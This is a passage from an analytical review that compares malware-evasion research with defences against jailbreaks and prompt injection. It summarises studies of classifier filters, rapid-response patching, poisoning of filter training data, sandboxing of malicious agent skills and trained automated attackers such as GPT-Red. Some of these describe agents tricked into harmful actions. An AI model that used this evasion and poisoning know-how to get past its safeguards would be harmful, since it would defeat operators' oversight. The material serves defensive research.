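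However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, or 440,000 of the million prompts in the example, which is too many for any company to sell the service. The later version had a far lower refusal rate, but it was tested automatically rather than by the 183 attackers.

Sharma and colleagues chose that version's thresholds much as an antivirus vendor would. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. For ordinary multi-turn conversations, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point.

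The team also tested how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. These prompts got a harmful answer 16% of the time from a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with refusal training and an input filter, and 0.5% with refusal training and both filters. On these prompts, the filters reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had changed the question so much that even a model without safeguards no longer gave the forbidden answer. Others had padded their answers with technical detail to score better with the automated judge.

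Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older pair = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
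| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, the first using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic tried the last design on real traffic. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage design, and AISI's automated search later also got past Anthropic's filters.

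The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is harder to judge from such small counts. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, although the questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also changed between tests.

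The last design also supports the idea that detectors should differ from one another. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals. Its second stage is a separate classifier that reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. All of them were trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably came from their inputs.

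Anthropic's filters are larger models than the ones Nasr and colleagues broke, guard a narrow subject, and check the answer as well as the prompt. The attacks differ too. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon has to get them out of the model, and a filter can recognise them unless they are disguised. An injected instruction to delete a file contains only what an ordinary colleague might write. Because of these differences, the results don't show that Anthropic simply builds filters four or five times better. Predictions from the malware record were therefore accurate for the injection filters, but too pessimistic about how long a filter could hold out when the attacker needs something it can recognise.

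### Monotonic filters for text

A monotonic filter for text has existed since at least 2018. Spammers had long padded their messages with words that are common in honest e-mail. Fleshman and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew an ordinary filter could get every spam message past it by adding seven words in one collection of e-mails and four in another. When they forbade negative weights, adding words no longer helped the attacker, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second.

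The same constraint would work badly for a chatbot, because added words can change what a request means. Someone might ask how much of a certain medicine is fatal, then add that a child has just swallowed some and the ambulance is on its way. If a monotonic filter blocks the bare question, it must also block the longer message. A harmless app that contains every feature of a malicious one poses the same problem, but it will arise far more often with language.

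Suspicious features are also much easier to remove from a prompt than from malware, because malware has to keep the system functions it depends on, while a request doesn't depend on any particular word. A monotonic filter would stop an agent from evading detection by burying a request in harmless text, but not by rewording it.

Anthropic's output filter is monotonic in a limited sense. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually moved from scoring each point in the answer separately to using the highest score so far. This matches how the filter operates, since it can't undo a decision to stop an answer. Harmless text at the end of an answer therefore can't offset harmful text earlier in it, just as later lines in a log can't reverse a malware verdict in the monotonic dynamic detector. Text before the harmful part can still lower that part's score, because the filter reads each word in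 context.

### Certificates for text

Certificates can also cover edits that change a text's meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate against any one-word change would force a sentiment classifier to give all three the same verdict, so at least one would be wrong. Earlier researchers avoided this by certifying only against synonyms, which leaves out most of the ways to reword a sentence.

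Prompts are also too short for random deletion to give much protection. A program of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left after the detector deletes 99.5% of them, but a prompt of 200 words would have one. To keep about 20 words, the filter could delete only 90%. Even if every damaged copy got the same verdict, the largest possible certificate would be

log 0.5 / log 0.9 ≈ 6.6,

or six words. A jailbreak agent that writes free text can change all 200.

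*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* suggests another approach, judging only what the attacker can hardly change. For a jailbreak, that is the information in the answer. An attacker can replace every word of the prompt but still needs a usable reply, so a filter that checks the reply judges the part that can vary least. Disguising the reply weakens this protection, much as encryption defeated the static detector in the 2020 contest, and attackers now lose less accuracy by doing so than they once did.

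## Layered protection, monitoring of behaviour and fast updates

The encrypted files that beat the winning detector in Microsoft's 2020 contest had to unpack themselves when they ran. A commercial antivirus product can observe this unpacking because it monitors programs while they run.

### The layers of an antivirus product

When a file reaches a computer, the product compares it with stored signatures and usually applies a static model. If the computer is online, the product can also look the file up on the vendor's servers, which hold newer signatures and records of known files. If the file passes these checks and the user runs it, the product can still stop the program when it makes changes typical of malware, and can sometimes undo them.

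AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much each layer adds. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malicious files. It scanned the files with each product offline and online, then ran any that neither scan had detected. The table shows the share of files stopped by the end of each stage.

| Stage | Average of 20 products | Lowest product | Microsoft Defender |
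|---|---|---|---|
| Scan without a connection | 91.2% | 56.1% | 89.2% |
| Scan with a connection | 96.8% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| After running the remaining files | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.93% |

The average product missed about 320 files in the online scan but only 21 after running them, so this last stage stopped about 93% of what the scans had missed. Panda had the weakest offline scan but still stopped 99.17% of the files overall. It also raised 54 false alarms, the most of any product, while Kaspersky raised two.

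These files were ordinary malware in circulation that no agent had edited to evade the products, so the test shows what the later layers add but not how often an evasion agent would succeed. Ten of the 20 products use one of three scanning engines, so a file that evades one engine may get past the scans of several brands.

### Why static tests understate full products

MAB-Malware achieved evasion rates of 74% and 98% against research detectors and 32% to 48% against three commercial products. The commercial rates apply only to the products' static components. Song and colleagues also ran the products on machines with a simulated internet, so the products couldn't reach their vendors' servers. A 48% evasion rate therefore doesn't mean that 48% of the files would have infected a customer.

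Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files so that they passed the static checks, then ran them. Two products blocked all 30. The third product's behaviour monitoring missed every one, and the ransomware encrypted the machine's files and displayed its demands. The product's online version, however, detected all 30. So none of the files got past a fully connected product, but with a sample of 30, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 10%.

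The edits in this literature should have little effect on behaviour monitoring, because they are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. If an agent's edits got 40% of files past the scans, and the last layer stopped 93% of those, the rate in the AV-Comparatives test, about 2.8% of the files would succeed. This estimate is rough because the 93% comes from files that ordinarily get past a scan, which may be easier or harder to stop than edited ones.

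An attacker can also train against a product that monitors behaviour. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025) reports that a language model trained by reinforcement learning evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time.

More recent results also show a wide gap between research detectors and commercial products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered tens of thousands of malicious files from two collections with five automatic tools and kept the best result for each file. Of the files that a standard research detector had originally caught, 98.4% in one collection and 92.2% in the other evaded it after alteration. Most of the leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted the altered files, although some lesser-known ones did badly.

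Commercial static detection may fail against an attacker who targets it directly. MalwareTotal, one of the five tools, evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time, its developers reported. Song and colleagues suggest that vendors may accept such weaknesses because they have to stop the malware in circulation today and because real attackers probably use other methods. Vendors can keep some detection rules on their own servers, which AV-Comparatives notes makes it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly.

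### Drift in malware

Malware changes as its writers pack programs differently, rearrange the code or call other system functions. Vendors therefore have to retrain their detectors constantly, but the Android experiments showed that routine updates can undo some of the protection from adversarial training.

A vendor also needs to know when a family of malware has changed, and how. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, train a program to describe a family with readable rules, such as "this field equals 72 and that one is at least 48". They do this for older and newer samples, apply both sets of rules to the same files and calculate

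*d* = (files on which the two sets disagree) / (all files).

A large *d* indicates drift, and an analyst can compare the rules to see which properties changed. The method detected drift with 92% accuracy across six families. However, the "newer" samples were files that MAB-Malware had altered to evade a detector. The test therefore shows that the method can detect an evasion agent's edits, but it did not measure how well the method detects the gradual changes that human authors make.

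### Poisoned updates

Constant retraining gives attackers another target. A vendor receives far too many files to label by hand, so automatic systems label most of them. If a file fools those systems, it enters the training data labelled harmless, and the next detector learns to let similar files through. Attackers can cause this deliberately, which is called poisoning. Song and colleagues kept their altered files off VirusTotal because many vendors retrain on files from there.

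Košťál and Jureček measured how much wrong labels can damage a malware detector. They added altered malicious files to its training data, varying the number of files and the share labelled "harmless". Before they added these files, 26.1% of a separate set of altered files evaded the detector. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% evaded it. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

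Adding the same files with correct labels made the detector harder to evade, as in adversarial training. They still helped when 10% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 20% or more. A second, more varied collection gave similar results, although the detector tolerated slightly more wrong labels. The exact percentages depend heavily on the data. The first collection was so uniform that a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second.

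### Cisco's version for language models

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe a system at Cisco that openly copies malware defence. They argue that no known method can stop every new attack on a language model, so defenders should focus on responding quickly, as antivirus vendors do.

Every night, a program collects new research papers, security blogs and reports of vulnerabilities. It gives each possible threat a priority score from 0 to 5:

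*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack. Research papers get a lower *S* because they may be theoretical or lack peer review. If *S* falls from 5 to 2, *P* falls by one point. Analysts may therefore deal with a cruder attack already in use before a learned attack known only from a paper.

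Analysts review the highest-scoring threats and, where a signature is suitable, write one using YARA, a tool originally built for malware. They check each signature against a large store of prompts to see what else it would block, then release it gradually. Other software uses the new technique to generate attacks for training the slower, learned filter, which Swanda and colleagues expect to recognise more variations than a signature can.

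Releasing a new version of the learned filter takes days to weeks. The new version first runs in shadow mode, classifying prompts without blocking any, so engineers can compare its results with the current version's. Engineers then move customers to it gradually and can return them to the old version immediately. This caution reflects the antivirus industry's experience with faulty updates that broke customers' systems, including CrowdStrike's in 2024.

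Measuring the false alarm rate also requires very accurate labels. Suppose an operator will accept one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts, but 1% of the test prompts labelled "harmless" are really attacks. A perfect filter would flag those attacks and appear to raise false alarms at about ten times the permitted rate. The system therefore combines human labels with verdicts from several language models, signatures and the original sources.

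Swanda and colleagues say that customer use has validated their system, but they publish no detection or false alarm rates. They also don't report how long it takes to produce a working signature for a new attack, or how many rewordings of an attack a signature catches. Their paper shows that a company can organise prompt filtering much like antivirus protection, but not that the filtering works equally well.

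### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a defence can generalise from very few attacks. They gave it one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. They then had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, asking for different harmful things, and used these to update the defence. They tested it on new jailbreaks of the same types and on unseen variants.

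The best of five methods retrained an input filter on the imitations. It reduced the success rate of the same types of attack more than 240-fold and of the variants more than 15-fold, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the imitations, and 1.3% of the time when the full number of imitations was used.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to block, much like Cisco's signatures. After one example of an attack, these patterns reduced attacks of the same type more than 15-fold, but they were much less effective against variants, as malware signatures are.

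The models in this test, including GPT-4o, are now several generations old. More importantly, the researchers chose the variants in advance, and no attacker tried to find a way past the updated filter. A 15-fold reduction against fixed variants may therefore be a poor predictor of how the updated filter would perform against an agent that learns from its verdicts.

### Drift in jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They based many of the jailbreaks on a website where users voted for those that worked, and used the votes to simulate how each one spread. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

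Piet and colleagues then retrained the filter every week, using its own classifications as labels for the new prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the filter without retraining. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better. However, the method needed enough labelled data to start with. With only one week of labelled data and a false positive rate of 0.3%, the self-labelling filter missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, while a filter retrained with correct labels missed 0.2%.

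Self-labelling works if each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the filter to recognise most of them. People wrote the jailbreaks in this collection, and the researchers assumed that nobody was adapting them to the filter. In their tests, the filter caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated attacks it had never seen.

If such attacks had arrived in large numbers, the filter would have labelled most of them harmless and trained on those labels. In the malware experiment, wrong labels on 20% of the added files made a detector easier to evade. Piet and colleagues did not test whether this also happens with prompts, but an agent that can already evade a self-labelling filter might weaken it further without trying to.

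Attackers can also defeat filters of this kind by poisoning their training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied the Rapid Response method, which Anthropic uses in its safeguards, and found that corrupting 1% of the training data could make a filter block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks.

### Judging a prompt or an agent by its effects

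Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that classifies prompts by their effects, somewhat as a sandbox does with programs. If a prompt has produced a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the request in it with ten others that a model would normally refuse. It then checks whether a small language model answers them. If the model gives at least five different kinds of harmful answers, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

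This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two unfamiliar automated attacks. It did worse than the retrained filter on familiar jailbreaks, and its false positive rate was about 1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the filter's training data.

Agent skills offer a closer parallel to running malware in a sandbox. These are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent a new ability, such as working with a particular service. Anyone can publish one, and a malicious skill can make the agent steal passwords or install other malware. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners that read a skill's files with a system that runs the skill in a sandbox.

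The system runs a working agent in the sandbox and records which files the agent reads and writes and what it sends over the network. When the agent opens a sensitive file, it gets a marker instead of the real contents. The system traces the marker through later steps and raises an alarm if data derived from it goes to an unapproved address. It also raises an alarm if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

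Ji and colleagues tested three detectors on 622 real malicious skills, in their original form and under two kinds of disguise that kept the harmful behaviour. They measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless skills, some also disguised.

| Detector | Original skills caught | First disguise | Second disguise | False alarms | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
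| Language model asked for a verdict | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
| Sandbox | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

The static scanner was the best detector for undisguised skills and by far the worst for disguised ones. The sandbox's results hardly changed, because the disguises left the behaviour intact. The malware record predicts this result, but the comparison favours the sandbox, because Ji and colleagues had tuned the first disguise against this scanner and neither disguise was designed to evade the sandbox.

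Tracing the marker also kept the sandbox's false positive rate on the harmless skills at 2%. Without it, the rate rose to 16%, because many harmless skills read sensitive files or use the network. Even with a 2% false positive rate, if 300 of a marketplace's 40,000 skills were malicious, a sandbox that caught 87% of them would raise about 261 true alarms and 794 false ones. Human reviewers could probably handle that many alarms, because each version of a skill needs checking only once.

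Most of the malicious skills that the sandbox missed did nothing harmful during the test, usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. An agent might refuse an instruction in the test and obey it the next day, whereas an ordinary program normally runs the same code on the user's machine as in the sandbox, unless its author has made it detect sandboxes. Ji and colleagues also expect malicious skills to include instructions for the agent to detect a sandbox and behave differently in it.

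Checking a chatbot's actual answer avoids this problem because the filter examines what the user would receive, not the result of a test run. However, the filter has to interpret the answer, and an attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form. By contrast, a system that traces a password file doesn't need to interpret the text around it.

Monitoring an agent's actions works best when the defender can state in advance what the agent must never do, such as sending passwords to an unknown server. But the injection that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter used an ordinary e-mail function, so a monitor could have detected the harm only by comparing the action with what the user had asked for.

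### How much a fast patch achieves

Suppose an attacker needs a time *D* to find a working attack, and the defender then needs a time *P* to notice and block it. If the attacker starts looking for another only after the block, the share of the time during which some attack works is

*P* / (*P* + *D*).

AISI's experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak one well-protected model. If the provider took a week to respond to each jailbreak, a similar attacker would have a working one 96% of the time. Responding within an hour would reduce this to 12.5%. But if an agent could find each new jailbreak in an hour, the figure would rise to 50%, and an attacker who prepared several in advance could have one ready almost all the time.

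A patch therefore has to make the agent's next search longer, because responding faster is not enough against an agent that searches just as fast. An exact signature adds almost nothing to *D* if the agent can get past it by changing one byte or a few words. A filter that also recognises variants can add much more. If it makes each attempt 15 times less likely to succeed, an agent that used to need 20 attempts on average will need about 300. On a hosted model, the filter would block most of those attempts, and the provider could notice the blocked prompts.

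This estimate uses the 15-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues measured on fixed variants, so it is probably too optimistic for an agent that adapts. An agent that can switch to a different type of attack may lose little time. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Piet and colleagues measured how long a trained agent takes to recover after an update. The malware results suggest that recovery could be quick, since REPLICANT needed only about seven queries per app on average after practising on a different detector.

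The value of a patch also depends on how quickly the harm occurs. An antivirus update comes too late for the first victims of a malware campaign but can protect the next million computers. A patch against a prompt injection planted on many web pages could work the same way. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because no update can take the answer back. Misuse that requires weeks of questions gives the provider more time to respond, as long as the provider notices the first successful jailbreak.

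## Where malware and jailbreaks differ

The malware results come from detectors that classify files, and a language model is a different kind of target. Some of the differences help the attacker and others help the defender. Even when two problems look similar, an overlooked difference can make a prediction from one fail on the other.

### The argument from security history

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for learning from the past. They predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers find more principled defences, which offer guarantees instead of patching known attacks.

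A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream, so anything a user types can act as a command. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite parts of a computer's memory, often making the machine treat data as code. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities, and decades of work on securing C and C++ programs have not ended them. The lasting remedies are to use a language such as Rust, which prevents most of these errors, or to prove mathematically that the code is correct.

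When they wrote, bloggers also kept lists of working jailbreaks, while each defence took substantial effort and stopped only some attacks. Defenders in that position fall behind unless they can make attacks harder. Finally, developers add safety training after a model has learned nearly everything else, so the model can act on many inputs that the safety training never covered. Similarly, the designers of internet routing did not build in a way to verify the routes that networks announce, and adding one later has proved difficult.

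These examples come mostly from memory safety, networking and spacecraft software. Only one involves malware, and it concerns programs that behave innocently while an analyst watches. The example closest to a malware detector is an image classifier, for which about 9,000 papers have produced no satisfactory long-term defence. The malware record can therefore serve as a separate check on the argument, which it partly supports. Retraining on known attacks failed against new edits, while monotonic detectors, a principled defence, withstood attacks that only added content. But monotonic detectors also missed more malware, and an operator may not think the guarantee is worth the extra missed malware.

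The comparison with memory safety suggests a defense against prompt injection. Some systems make an AI agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these systems because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. However, the systems can handle only a limited range of tasks. There is no similar boundary between trusted and untrusted text for jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose requests the model is meant to answer.

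Later evidence has weakened the step about cost the most. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated that a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for the two best-defended models. Attackers may still be winning in a literal sense, since AISI had broken every system it tested up to December 2025. But the prediction sets no limit on the time or money a win may take, so rising costs cannot count against it.

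### Observing harm and judging it

A researcher can run a program and watch it encrypt files, but has to read a piece of text to judge whether it is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the need for this judgment is one reason attacks on language models are harder to define and measure than earlier attacks on machine learning. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so a developer can't specify exactly what a filter should stop. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

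This difference helps defenders against malware, but it also hinders jailbreak agents, which have to learn from the same unreliable judgements. Even exact rules can produce wrong judgements. OpenAI trained attackers to make a model break simple rules, such as never using certain symbols, and used a program to check the replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers commonly found requests for which an innocent reply technically broke the rule.

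The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a program that does no harm in a test run may still be harmful. Some malware looks for signs of a virtual machine, such as a small hard drive, and Williams-King and colleagues note that much of the ransomware written by Russian groups does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. Context matters for programs too, since a thief can do serious harm with the same remote-control software that a support engineer uses for normal work.

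Prompt injection resembles malware here because the harm is usually an action that a program can check. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 39 of the 41 scenarios had an automatic check on whether the agent took the harmful action. In 32 of them, the organisers also used a language model to judge the agent's reply, mainly to check whether it hid the attack from the user.

### Training the model not to answer

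A malware detector can only let a file through or stop it, and the attacker already has the malware. A jailbreak attacker usually wants something that the language model has to write. Rando and colleagues present the view that this makes jailbreaks easier to prevent. An image classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, whereas instructions for building explosives are unwelcome whatever the prompt. If a developer could stop a model from ever writing them, the wording of the prompt would no longer matter.

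They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own, then combine the answers. Removing the knowledge from the model is also difficult, because the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon overlaps with ordinary biology. A model that has stopped giving an answer may also still have the information in its weights.

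Being able to train the target should still favour the defender, and OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest test so far of how much. OpenAI trained this attacker from GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning, using about as much computing power as it used for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and one place to put its text, such as a web page or an e-mail. It can try drafts on a defending model before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task, and both learn from the result.

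OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios copied from the competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. For strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

The best of these figures are closer than earlier language model results to the near-zero evasion rates against hardened malware detectors. They may overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because GPT-Red had not trained against the finished model. In the Android tests, hardened detectors did far worse against freshly trained attackers than against ones that had learned nothing new. But Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

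The results also concern prompt injection, where the argument about unwelcome answers is weakest. A developer can't train an agent never to send e-mails or delete files, because the agent has to be able to do both. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues report no comparable success rates for jailbreaks.

### The freedom of language

Researchers who attacked image classifiers usually allowed only tiny changes to each pixel. This limit made success easy to measure, and they could use the model's gradient to calculate strong attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, since a forbidden answer is a failure whatever the prompt looks like. The attacker therefore has far more possible attacks to choose from. But automated search is also harder, because text can't change by tiny degrees as a pixel can. Existing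 gradient-based searches do little better than random ones.

Language therefore favours attackers, but it may help inventive people more than it helps programs.

Real malware authors also have more freedom than the published experiments suggest. They can rewrite a program's source code or encrypt the whole program, while researchers restricted evasion agents to a fixed list of edits. Hardened Android detectors lost most of their protection when McFadden and colleagues lengthened that list. Malware detectors already face attackers with many options, and the freedom of language makes this problem worse for jailbreak defenses.

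Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, exactly defined problems. They also present the opposing view, that the field left such toy problems behind because it was ready to tackle real-world security. Malware research gives some support to both views. A fixed list of edits let researchers compare trained agents with random choice and measure the effect of repeated hardening, which few jailbreak studies have done. But testing with that list alone would have hidden how little protection remained once the attacker had new edits.

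Another complaint is that companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. Rando and colleagues therefore distrust claims of progress. Newer models may resist typical attacks better but still fail against the best ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* partly addresses this. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. However, FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and on some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

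### Attackers that are themselves language models

The malware agents described so far started without knowing which edits work and learned this from their own attempts. A jailbreak agent built on a language model starts with what the model has learned about language and people, and each new generation of models gives it a better start. The targets also improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of better attackers and better targets in more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

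They removed the refusal training from 22 open models so that these would agree to act as attackers, and tested them with four known jailbreak methods on 29 targets. They measured general ability by the share of questions each model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Stronger models were both better attackers and harder targets. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the gap between them is

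δ = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

For a typical target, the attack success rate *s* roughly follows

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker as able as its target would succeed about 31% of the time. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed about 9% of the time against a target that scores 80%, and about 68% of the time if they swapped roles. If both sides improve and the gap stays the same, the predicted rate doesn't change. A model already in use becomes easier to break as stronger attackers appear. Panfilov and colleagues treat human attackers' ability as fixed, so human attackers should find each new generation of models harder to break.

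Safety training can break this pattern. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their test scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually intensive safety training. They also warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack might do better than expected from its general ability.

Later results confirm that warning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open models to jailbreak GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025. In conversations of several turns, training raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter attacker from 27.5% to 90.0% on one standard set of requests. It raised the rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker from 59.1% to the same 90.0%, which removed the larger attacker's advantage. On a second set, the larger attacker kept a small lead, at 91.0% against 84.5%. Removing a 14-billion-parameter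 attacker's refusals was much less effective than training, with a success rate of 52.5% on the first set.

Training has not enabled small attackers to jailbreak the newest models reliably. The attacker that Yu and colleagues trained rarely succeeded on a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. GPT-Red, which started from a leading model, found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, but these were injections rather than jailbreaks, so the results are not directly comparable.

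Dziemian and colleagues found that general ability is also only weakly linked to resistance among leading models. Human attackers succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both models were highly capable. FAR.AI's prices varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. These findings are compatible with the trend that Panfilov and colleagues measured across targets ranging from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3. Ability can matter a great deal over that range, even if investment in safeguards matters more among models of similar ability.

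If a stronger attacker can be built, the advantage therefore goes to whoever has the best model and the money to train it. For now, that is usually the developer, who can train the latest model as an attacker, use it to test the next model before release, and keep the attacker private. This advantage shrinks as open models improve, especially for developers who have published a model's weights and cannot recall them.

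### People against automated attackers

Automated attackers may not be good enough to replace people in testing a defence. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. The search used a language model to vary its most promising prompts. It was separate from the attacker the team trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned agents.

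The comparison also favours the crowd. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, but the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Three runs of the search would break about 97% of the scenarios if each run had an independent 69% chance of success on each scenario, but the search would probably fail on some scenarios every time.

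*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of attacks, with 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand, although they solved some creative challenges about five times faster by hand. Automation may not have caused the whole difference, because people who can automate an attack may be more skilled to begin with. The researchers also identified automation partly by a large number of attempts, and more attempts make success more likely.

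OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports the widest gap. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

| Comparison | People | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, all participants together | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | 75% | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% |
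| OpenAI, GPT-Red | 13% | 84% |

Wallace and colleagues describe the 13% for people as an average success rate, whereas the 100% from Nasr and colleagues pools everyone's successes. GPT-Red could also practise on the defending model, often with access to its word probabilities. Without any practice, an untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people did on average. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not universally better, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not find.

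Similarly, in Microsoft's 2020 malware contest, the winning detector stopped every file from an automated search but none from the team that encrypted whole programs. A learned attacker mainly tests the kinds of attack that its action space allows and its training rewards. Its success shows that the defence has a weakness, but other kinds of attack may still work when it fails. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient evidence of robustness.

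The test is more informative when the attacker is trained against many defenders. Like the MAGIC attacker, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it was trained against a single defender. Training against many encouraged it to search for weaknesses specific to each one.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training scenarios. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. It made the agent cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order another expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. REPLICANT likewise practised on a surrogate before it approached the real target.

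Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise strategies and using programs to explore them thoroughly. In their data, users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Some users may have switched methods because a challenge was proving difficult, so these figures don't show that combining the two made attacks less effective.
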